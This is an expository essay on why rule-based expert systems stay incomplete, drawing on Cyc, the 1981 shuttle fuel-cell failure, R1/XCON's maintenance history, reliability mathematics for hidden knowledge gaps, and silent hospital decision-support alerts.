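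Cyc contained facts such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). People rarely write such things down because every reader already knows them, so Cyc's staff had to find them indirectly. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff examined ordinary sentences for knowledge that the writer had taken for granted. In a sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that the head is the horse's. If "head" is changed to "roof", they know that the roof is the barn's. The staff would record that horses have heads and barns do not, and then look for the most general statement that still usually held, such as "animals have heads".

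General statements can cover cases that nobody has considered individually. Cyc would have needed about 100 million rules to record that a moose is not a mouse, and to do the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The staff instead gave it the standard biological classification and one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one group lies within the other. Cyc could then get the right answer for most of those pairs, which is real progress against missing rules.

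Cyc took far longer than a decade. Lenat and Marcus report that by 2023 it contained tens of millions of handwritten assertions, which took about 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat had led the project from the start, yet he and Marcus concede that its knowledge is "often not deep and broad enough".

A system may store a fact but be unable to use it in time. Cyc had a general theorem prover, a program that could in principle reason with anything in the knowledge base, but it was so slow that over a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. The team switched it off in about 2013 and noticed no effect except that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. By 2023 Cyc relied on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem, such as quadratic equations. When these are too slow for a new application, the team shows Cyc's chain of reasoning to human experts, asks how they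 avoid such a long route, and often writes another specialised reasoner. Extending Cyc to a new field can therefore take new programming even when it already has the facts, so some of the difficulty that McCarthy described remains.

Cyc did useful work in a project with the Cleveland Clinic. The researchers had statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link, such as one from a mutation through a protein and a chemical reaction to early osteoporosis. Some chains implied other effects, such as slightly raised vitamin D levels, which the researchers could check against patient records. Lenat and Marcus describe the project but don't say how many links it confirmed or ruled out.

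MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for practical use. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, concludes that the project failed after spending about $200 million, because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Marcus, who was Lenat's co-author and so isn't a neutral judge, calls Cyc neither a success nor a failure in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, and points out that few AI companies have stayed in business for 40 years.

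In both verdicts, the standard for Cyc is general artificial intelligence, a much more ambitious goal than curing brittleness in expert systems. There is little evidence on whether Cyc reduces brittleness. A good test would give an expert system unforeseen cases, once with access to Cyc and once without, but Lenat and Marcus report no such test. They say that a trustworthy system needs a realistic model of what it does and doesn't know. But when they describe how Cyc meets some of their requirements, they do not explain how it would recognise a question beyond its knowledge.

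### Causal models and the shuttle's fuel cell

Davis agreed that expert systems lacked common sense, but for programs that dealt with machines, he emphasized causal models most. A causal model describes the parts of a device, how they connect, what each one does, and how a change in one affects the others. He wanted programs to keep using rules and planned responses for problems engineers could anticipate, and to use causal models to work out what to do when no rule applied.

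The pump shows how this could help. Suppose a program has a model in which a working pump with at least one clear pipe produces normal flow. In row E, where Rule 3 gives the wrong answer, "continue", the model predicts normal flow, so the low reading means that something in the pump or the pipes is faulty. The program can detect the fault without a rule about worn impellers.

Davis took his main example from the second space shuttle mission, in November 1981. The shuttle had three fuel cells, which made electricity and water by combining hydrogen and oxygen in a reaction that used potassium hydroxide. In each cell, a flow of hydrogen carried the water to a separator, which sent it to the crew's drinking water tank. A meter at the outlet measured the water's pH, because a high reading could mean that potassium hydroxide was getting into the water.

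The table follows Davis's account. Times are in hours and minutes after launch.

| Time | What happened | How people interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The pH meters read high | A familiar anomaly that nobody had explained |
| Various times | The gas flow meters read high, and oxygen once went off the scale | Faulty sensors |
| 3:00 | Cell 1 carried less of the electrical load and the other two carried more | Cell 1 might be failing, possibly because water had flooded it |
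| 3:25 | Controllers asked the crew to test the pH by hand | If the meter was right, the drinking water might be contaminated |
| 4:25 | The crew were too busy to do the test | |
| 4:40 | Cell 1's share of the load fell significantly | A clear failure |
| 4:51 | Cell 1 was off and disconnected | |
| 5:48 | Engineers realised that the idle cell could explode | A kind of failure that nobody had anticipated |
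| 7:52 | Cell 1 ran again with its gas valves closed until its voltage fell to zero | This used up the gas left inside |

At the three-hour mark, the controllers considered purging cell 1, which would have cleared out the water. They decided against it because potassium hydroxide might come out with the water, solidify and block the purge line that all three cells shared. A rule such as "if a fuel cell is flooded, purge it" would have been too general here, and following it could have put the two healthy cells at risk. An engineer can work out this exception from the chemistry and the plumbing without ever having seen a blocked purge line.

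Shutting the cell down created the danger of an explosion. The pressure in an idle cell falls slowly, and can fall faster on one side than the other. If the difference becomes large enough, bubbles of gas can cross over, and the hydrogen and oxygen may combine explosively. The engineers worked this out 57 minutes after the shutdown, and making the cell safe took about two more hours. A rule to shut down a failed cell would have led to the same action people took, but writing a rule for what came next would have required someone to foresee the pressure problem.

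After the mission, engineers found that a small particle had blocked a nozzle in the water separator of cell 1, causing water to back up and flood the cell. The pH meter had been working correctly, but people dismissed its reading because high readings were familiar. This is the kind of empirical association that Davis criticised in expert systems. The engineers found the unforeseen hazard by reasoning about how the cell worked.

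*Space Shuttle Missions Summary* (2002) records that the failure still shortened the flight from a planned five days and four hours to two days and six hours, although NASA states that the crew achieved 90 percent of the mission's objectives.

Davis made clear that people did all the reasoning in this case. The case shows what kind of knowledge is needed to handle an unforeseen fault, but not that a program could use that knowledge equally well. Pearce compared two satellite diagnosis systems and found that the rules generated from a model did better. That is more direct evidence, but it doesn't show how the model-based system would have handled a fault in something the model left out.

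### What a causal model leaves out

Every causal model leaves something out. In 1984 a shuttle crew went to repair Solar Max, a satellite that observed the Sun. Their first attempt to attach to it failed because someone had added hardware near the attachment point without recording it in the documents. Davis concluded that people cannot reliably work out what to do if their picture of a device is incomplete. A program that reasoned perfectly from the documents would have made the same mistake.

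A model can also be accurate and still have the wrong level of detail. Engineers often treat a digital circuit as a network of parts that output only 0 or 1, and ignore the voltages in between. Some designs are correct on that description but fail when built, because of voltage effects it leaves out. A quantum-mechanical model of the same circuit would have far too much detail to give an answer. As Davis put it, a model is useful because it ignores things that seem unimportant, but any of those things may turn out to matter. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith saw the same gap between the world and the model that every computer program relies on.

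A pump model that includes the impeller can help with a worn impeller, because wear reduces the flow, which the model predicts. But if the model leaves out the seal, and a leaking seal doesn't affect the temperature or flow, every prediction matches the readings. The program then advises "continue", just as the three rules did. A causal model therefore helps most with missing or over-general rules about the parts it describes, but it can fail as easily as a set of rules when a concept is missing.

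Davis saw another advantage in models with explicit assumptions. An astronaut who disagrees with a life-support program has to decide whether to override it. If the program lists its assumptions, for instance that carbon dioxide is evenly spread, the astronaut can check whether they are true in the cabin at that moment, and may find a limit that the program does not detect by itself. This works only for assumptions that someone has thought to write down, and the engineers who documented Solar Max had no reason to record the assumption that no hardware would later be added near the attachment point.

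## Whether a knowledge base can ever be complete

Common sense, causal models and lists of assumptions all add knowledge to a system, but whether that knowledge can ever be complete depends on what "complete" means. A knowledge base is logically complete if every permitted combination of recorded findings leads to a conclusion. It is complete for the task if every situation that may arise leads to the right conclusion. A program can check logical completeness by working through the combinations, but it can't check completeness for the task this way because nobody has a list of all the situations that a pump or a patient may get into.

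### A pump monitor with an answer for everything

Suppose an engineer rewrites the pump monitor so that it gives an engineer's advice for all eight combinations of findings. Five rules are enough:

- If the pump is hot, the flow is low and the valve is open, then shut down.
- If the pump is hot, the flow is low and the valve is closed, then open the valve and look again.
- If the pump is hot and the flow is normal, then look for the source of the heat.
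- If the pump is cool and the flow is low, then investigate the low flow.
- If the pump is cool and the flow is normal, then continue.

The new monitor is logically complete, and an engineer who checked the eight combinations would approve every answer. But it is incomplete for the task, because its advice is still "continue" when the seal leaks.

No other set of rules for these three findings would do better. A sound seal and a leaking one can produce the same findings, so the rules must give the same advice for both, and that advice will be wrong for one of them. In general, a rule base can be complete for its task only if any two situations that need different answers differ in at least one recorded finding. Studying the rules can't establish whether this is true, because it depends on how pumps behave.

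Whether a knowledge base can be complete also depends on how specific its advice has to be. "Look for the source of the heat" is good advice whether a bearing has run dry or a cooling fan has stopped. A monitor that displayed "call an engineer" in every situation would never be badly wrong, but its advice would be too general to be useful.

A system can also be complete for its task without being logically complete. If a pump's valve is always open, the four combinations with a closed valve never occur. A monitor without rules for them would still have every rule it needs, although a checking program would report four gaps.

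### Davis's argument that failure is inevitable

In 1985 the panel *Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go?* discussed the limits of expert systems at an international AI conference in Los Angeles. Terry Winograd of Stanford chaired it. The other members were Randall Davis, the advocate of causal models; Stuart Dreyfus of the University of California at Berkeley; and Brian Cantwell Smith of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *AI Magazine* printed the transcript in two parts in 1989.

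Davis argued that occasional failure is unavoidable. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- People use expert systems in fields that they understand incompletely.
- A rule base for such a field will never contain all the knowledge it needs.
- Therefore the system is bound to fail occasionally throughout its life.

The claim about fields mostly describes how people choose their tools. If they understood a field completely, they could usually write an ordinary program to compute the answers. The conclusion also assumes that a case requiring the missing knowledge will eventually arrive, since the gap causes no failure until then. A system used only a dozen times may be retired before that happens, but the assumption is reasonable for a system used daily over many years.

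Davis's argument depends on the word "never". People may understand a field poorly today and well in twenty years, and a team that added knowledge faster than new questions appeared would eventually catch up. The argument therefore holds only if some knowledge is still missing for as long as the system is in use. That is plausible in medicine, where new diseases and drugs keep appearing, but it is not true in every field.

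A knowledge base can be complete in some very small fields. Four good rules would have covered the imaginary machine that the McDonnell Douglas volunteers learned to diagnose. (Many of the volunteers still built poor systems, so people may not write a complete rule base even when one exists.) A knowledge base can also be complete in closed fields, where nothing outside the recorded findings can matter. In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, which gives at most 3^9 = 19,683 positions. A rule base with a good move for each position is complete in both senses, because nothing besides the state of the board affects which move is good.

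Completeness is harder to rule out in fields governed by written law, because the law largely defines the right answer. A tax program cannot miss an undiscovered fact in the way that a medical program can miss an undiscovered bacterium. But the law does not describe every set of facts in advance. Suppose a benefit is payable to people who live alone, and a claimant's adult son sleeps at her home four nights a week. If no statute, regulation or court has settled whether she lives alone, the program needs a decision that nobody has made. Even a complete rule base also becomes incomplete as soon as a legislature amends the law.

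Davis could fairly reply that he was talking about fields that people understand incompletely, so tax tables and board games are not counterexamples. But that reply narrows his conclusion. Many of the if-then rules in use today compute taxes or check eligibility, and his argument is weaker for those than for medical advice.

### The other panellists

Smith's point holds however well people understand a field. A proof of correctness shows only that a program agrees with its model of the world, and nobody can predict when the model will fail to fit the world. For instance, someone could prove that the five-rule pump monitor always gives the specified advice. The proof would still be valid if the seal started to leak, even though the specified advice might then be wrong.

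Smith's argument applies to payroll programs as much as to expert systems, so it is broader than Davis's. It is also weaker in one respect, because Davis concluded that failures will happen, while Smith argued only that no one can prove that they won't happen or when they will.

Winograd argued that any choice of terms a designer makes before a system goes into use creates blindness, because it leaves people unable to deal with whatever the terms do not cover, such as the pump monitor's seal. The blindness may also affect the people who maintain the system. If operators report problems on a form with boxes for temperature, flow and valve position, a leaking seal may reach the engineers as an unexplained complaint about a pump with normal readings.

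Dreyfus argued that experts respond to a situation from long experience of similar ones, not by following rules. On this view, even a complete interview would leave gaps in the knowledge base, because some of what makes an expert good at the job is something nobody could write down as rules.

*Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (Menzies, 1996) describes a study by Shaw in which geologists built knowledge bases for the same field. They then reviewed one another's work and, after twelve weeks, their own. One expert understood only about three fifths of what she had written. She understood 31.2 percent of one colleague's knowledge base and agreed with 8.3 percent of it. If experts differ this much, it is unclear whose knowledge a complete knowledge base would contain.

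Even if Dreyfus is right, a program that follows rules may still reach the same answers as an expert in a different way, and MYCIN did about as well as specialists in its trial. But his argument makes it doubtful that enough interviews with experts would uncover every rule.

### Why people trust an exam for a doctor but not for a program

Davis replied that human experts face the same questions. Their knowledge is incomplete too, and nobody can prove that a doctor's understanding of disease fits the next patient. The shuttle controllers, for instance, were highly trained but still dismissed the correct pH reading.

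He also asked why people readily infer that a person who passes an exam can handle cases that were not in it, but hesitate to infer the same about a program that passes the same exam. The exam samples only a tiny part of the field in both cases, so it is not obvious what justifies the difference.

Part of the answer may be that examiners have long experience of people. A medical student who can choose the right antibiotic for meningitis almost certainly also knows that a patient who loses too much fluid will die, so examiners don't need to ask. MYCIN could choose the antibiotic, but it contained nothing about death. Examiners who infer what a student knows beyond the questions asked are relying on how knowledge is usually connected in people, and a program's knowledge may be connected differently or not at all.

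This explanation does not justify trusting people without limit or distrusting programs permanently. Users of a program with a long record could learn how well its test results predicted its later work. R1, Digital's program for configuring computers, left such a record.

### How R1 grew

R1 is an interesting test because Digital designed the computers itself. The company didn't have to discover how a natural process worked, and on any given day it sold a fixed list of components. A complete rule base might therefore seem possible.

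*The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the program, shows that this was far from true. In April 1979 he demonstrated a version with about 250 rules that could configure simple orders, and he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September it had about 750 rules. He was surprised that handling the special situations took twice as much knowledge as doing the basic task.

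The additions came from R1's mistakes. After R1 configured a set of orders, experts checked the results and discussed any mistakes they found with the developers. A discussion usually led to several new rules, one to correct the mistake and others to cover related situations that it had brought to the expert's mind. McDermott concluded that experts could apparently supply missing knowledge only when a mistake showed them what was missing. For two parts of the task, the experts swore that they had already told him everything, so he wrote those parts as ordinary procedures, but knowledge turned out to be missing there too.

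This gives Dreyfus some support, because the experts could recognise a bad configuration even when they had not been able to state the rule beforehand. But once they saw the mistake, they could state a rule, and it usually worked.

In October and November 1979, six experts checked R1's output for the 50 most recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. The developers fixed all 12, and people at Digital expected that R1 would soon configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly. But from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders.

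The reports had five causes, in roughly equal shares: errors in the component descriptions, incorrect configuration knowledge, missing configuration knowledge, errors in the input, and confusion by the person reporting. Only the first three are faults in R1 itself. They account for about three fifths of the reports, or roughly 24 per 100 orders. The validation had found about the same rate, with 12 mistakes in 50 orders.

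The match is partly luck, because by 1980 the orders had become more complex and McDermott's group had rewritten the program, which may have introduced new faults. The exam still seems to have given a fair estimate of how often R1 went wrong, but a poor one of how much the repairs would help, because new orders kept exposing new defects. McDermott thought R1's knowledge was still very incomplete because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

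### What the added rules were for

The number of rules in a system is an unreliable measure of how much knowledge it contains. When McDermott's group rewrote R1 in 1980, the number of rules fell from about 750 to about 500, although the new version could do some things the old one could not. The group eliminated about 150 rules by removing redundancy, finding generalisations and simplifying how the program worked. Most of the remaining reduction came from using a better programming language and dropping unnecessary tests.

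The rule base then grew to about 850 rules by December 1980. Only about 100 of the 350 new rules supplied missing knowledge that the problem reports had revealed. The other 250 let R1 do tasks that had not previously been required. Of these, about 100 dealt with customers' special requirements, another 100 worked out where to place the cabinets in a room, and 50 changed how R1 handled incomplete orders.

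A system can become incomplete for its task without any change in its rules or in the machines, as R1's rules for incomplete orders show. About 20 percent of orders lacked some necessary component. R1 added whatever was missing, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But when a factory received such an order, its staff assembled the parts they had and asked the customer about the rest. They couldn't use a configuration that included parts nobody had ordered, and in July 1980 a factory manager complained. R1 worked as its designers intended, but they had misunderstood what the factory needed.

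After Digital took over the program and renamed it XCON, the rule base kept growing. Polit, a Digital employee, said in his 1983 talk *R1 And Beyond* that the company continually modified it to accommodate new options, and that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON had about 3,300 rules and 5,500 component descriptions by November 1983, according to kube-dojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online chapter that summarises Bachant and McDermott's 1984 history of the program's first four years in use. Soloway and colleagues (1987) reported 6,200 rules in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*.

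| Date | Rules | What the developers had done | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Covered simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | Added special situations and more types of component | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewrote the program | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | Added new functions and filled reported gaps | McDermott |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Extended it to all VAX-11 computers made in the United States | Polit |
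| November 1983 | 3,300 | Extended it to all of Digital's high-volume systems | kube-dojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Kept up with changing products | Soloway and colleagues |

By 1987 about half of XCON's rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Wright (1993) cites a similar estimate from Digital, that 40 to 50 percent of its product knowledge changed each year. Soloway and colleagues described XCON's performance as satisfactory but found that the program was becoming harder to change. Digital was writing a successor in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

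This work did produce a reliable system. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes, puts the system's accuracy at 95 to 98 percent and says it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. Bobrow and colleagues gave a similar figure. Yet even at a steady 98 percent, 1,600 of those orders would have been configured incorrectly.

R1 therefore supports Davis's conclusion that failures continue, but it is weaker evidence for his explanation, because much of the new knowledge concerned products that did not exist when McDermott wrote the first rules. Problems arose both because existing computers were incompletely understood and because Digital kept designing new ones. The *Rule-Based Fortune* chapter suggests that missing rules could become rare while missing component descriptions remained a problem, as one would expect if the catalogue was changing faster than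 people could describe it.

### The Garvan thyroid system

A better test of Davis's explanation would be a system in a field that did not change. GARVAN-ES1, at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, nearly met this condition. It added comments to laboratory reports on thyroid tests to help general practitioners treat patients. Richards (2009) notes in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that it was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use, and that its developers maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989.

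The system interpreted the output of a laboratory unit that did not change during the project, so its developers could not blame new products, as Digital had. Even so, Menzies reports from Compton's records that the developers never reached a point where they could stop, because they kept finding major insights into the field, major conceptual errors or significant additions to make. Rules that had started out simple became complicated and confusing after years of corrections.

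Compton and Jansen, who studied the system's maintenance problems, suggested a reason. They argued that experts never report how they reach a decision but instead justify why it is correct, and that the justification varies with the context. A justification may be adequate where the expert gives it but become wrong when an engineer turns it into a general rule.

The pump monitor's original Rule 3 could have arisen this way. An engineer comparing an overheating pump with a healthy one might say that the healthy one can keep running "because it's cool". That is fine as an explanation of how the two pumps differ, but wrong as a rule about all cool pumps. The engineer left out the flow because it was normal in both. Every new comparison can expose another condition that nobody had a reason to mention before, so a rule base may keep growing even if nothing new is learned in the field.

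It is less certain that the knowledge base would have grown forever. Menzies plotted its size over time and found that a straight line and a logarithmic curve both fitted the data. He took a straight line as support for the view that the knowledge would never settle, and a logarithmic curve as a sign that the system was slowly approaching the truth. The institute took the system out of service before there was enough data to decide between the two.

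The choice matters less than Menzies suggests. A logarithmic curve rises ever more slowly, but it has no ceiling. If a knowledge base on such a curve gained 100 rules between the end of its first year and the end of its second, it would gain another 100 by the end of the fourth year and another 100 by the end of the eighth. Only a curve that levelled off would suggest a finished knowledge base. Since R1 lost a third of its rules without losing ability, some of the growth in a rule count may come from untidy repairs.

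A machine learning experiment avoids some of these difficulties because a program wrote the rules. Menzies describes how Catlett generated decision trees, which are branching sets of tests that lead to a conclusion, for eleven problems. He built some trees from all the available examples and others from a random half. The trees built from all the examples were more accurate on every problem, but they reduced error by only 0.97 percent on average. They were also 30 to 90 percent larger on all but one problem. The extra examples evidently included many small exceptions, each of which needed more branches and improved few answers.

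Catlett's trees were built from examples, so they may not behave like rules from an expert. But the pattern resembles R1's early history, in which special situations needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. If most of the missing knowledge concerns rare situations, a system can be right in nearly all cases and still lack a great deal of knowledge.

The histories of R1 and GARVAN-ES1 count against the assumption that a few rounds of corrections will complete a rule base. People at Digital made this assumption about a field that was entirely man-made. But the histories don't prove that a rule base in an incompletely understood field can never be complete. They cover only two systems, and researchers wrote about those systems partly because they were hard to maintain. A small medical rule base that someone finished in 1986 and never had to change would have given researchers little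 to write about.

GARVAN-ES1's successor, PEIRS, was much larger, and its developers used ripple-down rules, a method in which an expert corrects the system one case at a time. According to Menzies, the sponsors of PEIRS gave maintenance a permanent line in their budget. They expected an expert to review the system's diagnoses every day and change part of the knowledge base, with no end date.

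## Why gaps cause failures at unexpected times

A gap present in an expert system from the first day may not cause a failure for years. For example, the pump monitor's Rule 3 is wrong about cool pumps with low flow, but the first such pump may turn up on the day someone installs the monitor or ten years later. This is one reason to keep reviewing an expert system indefinitely, as the sponsors of PEIRS planned to.

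When a gap causes a failure depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of case occurs in actual use. Rushby gives the example of a text editor that has a 97 percent chance of running for eight hours without a failure when a secretary uses it, but only an 83 percent chance when a hacker does. The program and its faults are the same, but the hacker presumably tries more unusual things.

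### How long a gap can stay hidden

Suppose a fraction *q* of all cases require a certain piece of knowledge that the system lacks. The chance that a single case does not require it is 1 − *q*. If the cases are independent, these chances multiply, so the chance that *n* cases in a row do not require it is (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If a gap affects one case in 100,000, a system has about a 90 percent chance (0.99999^10,000) of handling 10,000 cases without running into it. At 100 cases a day, the system would take 100 days to handle those 10,000 cases.

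On average, the gap first causes a failure after 100,000 cases, or nearly three years at the same pace, but the timing varies widely. The failure has a one in ten chance of coming within the first 105 days and a one in ten chance of taking more than six years. Two hospitals could install the same system on the same day and treat the same mix of patients, yet have their first failures from this gap years apart.

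The average wait for a failure does not get shorter as time passes. If none of the first 50,000 cases has met the gap, the average wait is still another 100,000 cases. A long run of correct answers is some evidence that *q* is small, but showing that *q* is as low as one in 100,000 takes a very long run.

Real cases are often not independent. If a plant installs forty pumps in the same month, their seals tend to wear out at about the same time. The monitor might encounter no leaking seals for five years and then a dozen in the sixth.

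### Two hundred rare gaps

A large system may have many gaps that each affect very few cases. Suppose it has 200 gaps, each affects one case in 100,000, and no case involves more than one. The system then fails in 200 of every 100,000 cases, or one in 500.

Over the first 10,000 cases, each gap has a 9.5 percent chance of causing a failure, so about 19 of the 200 do. Even if the developers repair each of these perfectly as soon as it causes a failure, about 181 gaps remain. The system still fails in about one case in 550, which is only about a tenth less often than before the repairs.

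| Cases so far | Time at 100 cases a day | Gaps left | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 200 | 1 in 500 |
| 10,000 | 100 days | 181 | 1 in 550 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 years | 74 | 1 in 1,360 |
| 300,000 | 8.2 years | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

Every failure in this example comes from a different gap, so each one comes as a surprise and looks unrelated to the others. R1's developers saw something similar after their first round of repairs, although rewriting the program may also have added new faults.

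A gap that affected one case in 100 would almost certainly appear within the first 500 cases, and repairing it would prevent about 50 times as many failures as repairing the 19 rare gaps together.

### Adams's data on IBM software

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published data on how much these rates vary in real software. He had traced every failure reported over several years in nine of the company's most widely used products to its origin. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, grouped the faults by how often each would cause a failure for a typical user. The table gives their averages for the nine products.

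| Years of use per failure, for one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults would each cause a failure for a typical user about once in 5,000 years. IBM could learn about these faults because it had so many customers. With 5,000 copies in use, such a fault causes about one failure a year. The developers of an expert system that runs at a single factory or hospital have no failures at other sites to learn from.

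If the 200 gaps followed the same distribution, about three of them would cause more than half of the failures. The developers would probably find those three early, and the system would improve so quickly that people might think it was nearly finished. But about 120 gaps would belong to the two rarest groups, which together cause only 2.9 percent of failures. How much those gaps matter depends on the harm they can do. A text editor that loses a paragraph once in 5,000 years is hardly a problem, but a dosing rule that fails as rarely could kill a patient every year if 5,000 hospitals used it.

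IBM's products were conventional programs, including an operating system and a database system, so gaps in rule bases may be distributed differently. But Catlett's decision trees suggest a similar pattern, because the extra examples added many branches that corrected few answers.

According to Cobb and Mills, Adams also traced most failures to earlier attempts to fix other failures. The high-current rule that an engineer added to the pump monitor caused trouble in the same way. If repairs create new gaps, the failure rate will fall more slowly than in the 200-gap example and may even rise.

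### A limit on the remaining failure rate

Nobody can know how often an undiscovered fault will cause a failure, but Bishop and Bloomfield showed in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* that it is still possible to put an upper limit on the total failure rate from such faults.

If a fault causes failures at a rate *r* and people have used the program for a time *t*, the chance that the fault is still hidden is *e*^(−*rt*), where *e* is about 2.718. (For rare faults, this is nearly the same as the earlier formula.) The fault's expected contribution to future failures is its rate multiplied by this chance, or *r* × *e*^(−*rt*). This is small if *r* is large, because someone has probably found the fault already, and also if *r* is small, because the fault rarely causes failures. It is greatest when *r* = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(*et*). A program that started with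 *N* faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most *N*/(*et*).

For 200 gaps and 100,000 cases, the limit is one failure in about 1,360 cases. The example in the 200-gap table exactly reaches this limit because every gap has the rate that does the most harm after 100,000 cases. If the gaps had widely differing rates, as IBM's faults did, the expected failure rate would be lower.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the theory with test data from three programs with 31 distinct faults between them. Most times to failure were longer than the minimum the theory predicted.

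Using this limit requires an estimate of *N*. For ordinary software, the number of lines of code gives a rough idea of how many programming mistakes to expect. It is harder to see how the number of rules in a knowledge base could indicate how many are missing.

The limit also assumes that someone finds and corrects each fault the first time it causes a failure. If it takes *d* failures before anyone corrects a fault, the limit is *d* times as high. If nobody ever recognises the failures, the failure rate doesn't fall, however long the system has been in use.

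Finally, the limit assumes a stable mix of cases. Bishop and Bloomfield noted that the failure rate may peak when people start using a program in a new way, because earlier use has not exposed the faults that affect the new use. They expected these peaks to average out over a long period if the same kinds of use kept recurring.

### When the world changes and the rules do not

A change in the mix of cases can make an old gap an urgent problem. Suppose the plant starts drawing its water from a river, and grit in the water wears out the impellers. Cool pumps with low flow go from one case in 100,000 to one in 100. At 100 cases a day, Rule 3 now fails every day instead of every few years, even though nobody has changed the rules or the pumps.

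*Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) studied what turned dormant faults into failures in a large operating systems product during its first two years after release. The mix of triggers changed over that time. Rushby warned that reliability predictions may be inaccurate if the operational profile shifts between testing and use, or if the software keeps changing. He thought both conditions were typical of AI software.

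Other changes make a correct rule wrong. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who weren't already taking a drug to help them quit. The list of such drugs included varenicline, which US regulators had approved in 2006 as an oral drug for quitting smoking. The list didn't specify how patients took varenicline, but that didn't matter as long as people used it only to quit smoking.

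In 2021 regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the organisation's drug database, the software automatically added it to the list. The system then treated smokers who used the spray as if they were already getting help to quit, so the alert did not appear. One of the paper's authors discovered the problem after he happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checked his organisation's lists.

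The people who wrote the rule in 2006 could not have named the nasal spray as an exception, but they could have limited the list to forms of the drug that act on the whole body. The paper recommends considering such a limit even for drugs that have only one form so far.

A precaution of this kind can also create a gap. Another organisation had an alert for patients receiving two drugs of the same type, but had set it to ignore pairs taken by different routes. This is sensible for someone who uses an antifungal drug both in a shampoo and by mouth. But the setting also suppressed the alert for patients taking one anticoagulant by mouth and another by injection, a combination that was probably a mistake.

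Medical advice changes, just as drugs do. Prictor (2022) points out in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* that errors can accumulate in these systems as medical bodies revise their guidelines and manufacturers announce new reasons not to prescribe a drug. Some updates can wait, but others, such as product recalls, are urgent.

### Hospital alerts that went silent

Hospitals often log their alerts, so researchers can sometimes work out when a failure began, even if nobody noticed it at the time. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

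One involved amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that often disturbs the thyroid. The hospital's alert suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert.

At first this had no visible effect. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the alert still appeared for them. New patients had the new code, but they did not need the alert until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell gradually as some patients stopped taking amiodarone and others started.

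In February 2013, Adam Wright was demonstrating the system and chose this alert as an example, but it failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The staff fixed the rule the next day, more than three years after the code had changed. The researchers compared the number of alerts before and after the malfunction and estimated that about 9,800 had failed to appear. The number of patients affected was smaller, because the same patient could trigger the alert several times.

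The discovery prompted the group to plot how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over time. An alert reminding doctors to order lead tests for two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Someone had apparently added two conditions to the rule by accident, one about the child's sex and the other about whether the child smoked, without specifying which answers would satisfy them. The system treated both conditions as false for every child, so the rule never fired. The malfunction lasted 850 days, and the researchers estimated that it prevented about 177,000 alerts.

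The hospital's records did little to explain this. Staff were supposed to record every rule change in a log, but it had no entry for this rule since 2006, and a software problem had damaged the separate automatic log. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had said.

The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts, and users reported them quickly. In one, after a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy included reminders to order a mammogram and a cholesterol test. In the other, an outside service that classified drugs stopped identifying any drug as an antiplatelet, a group that includes aspirin. The system then recommended antiplatelet treatment for patients with coronary artery disease who were already receiving it.

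A doctor who sees a reminder to order a mammogram for a baby boy knows that something is wrong, but usually has no reason to suspect that a reminder is missing. In the 2022 series, users exposed three of the nine malfunctions by complaining about irrelevant alerts, in one case with the comment "cyclosporine is eye drops!" The missing alerts for smokers went unnoticed until an advertisement revealed them.

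### Separating knowledge gaps from coding and data errors

None of the four malfunctions in Boston came from a gap in medical knowledge. One way to check for such a gap is to read the rule to a specialist in plain English. The advice to test the thyroid of anyone who had taken amiodarone for a year was as sound in 2013 as in 2009, so a specialist would have accepted it. The system only lacked the fact that the code 7099 meant amiodarone. By contrast, a specialist would object to a rule that assumed every patient on varenicline was already getting help to stop smoking, because some of them were using it for dry eyes.

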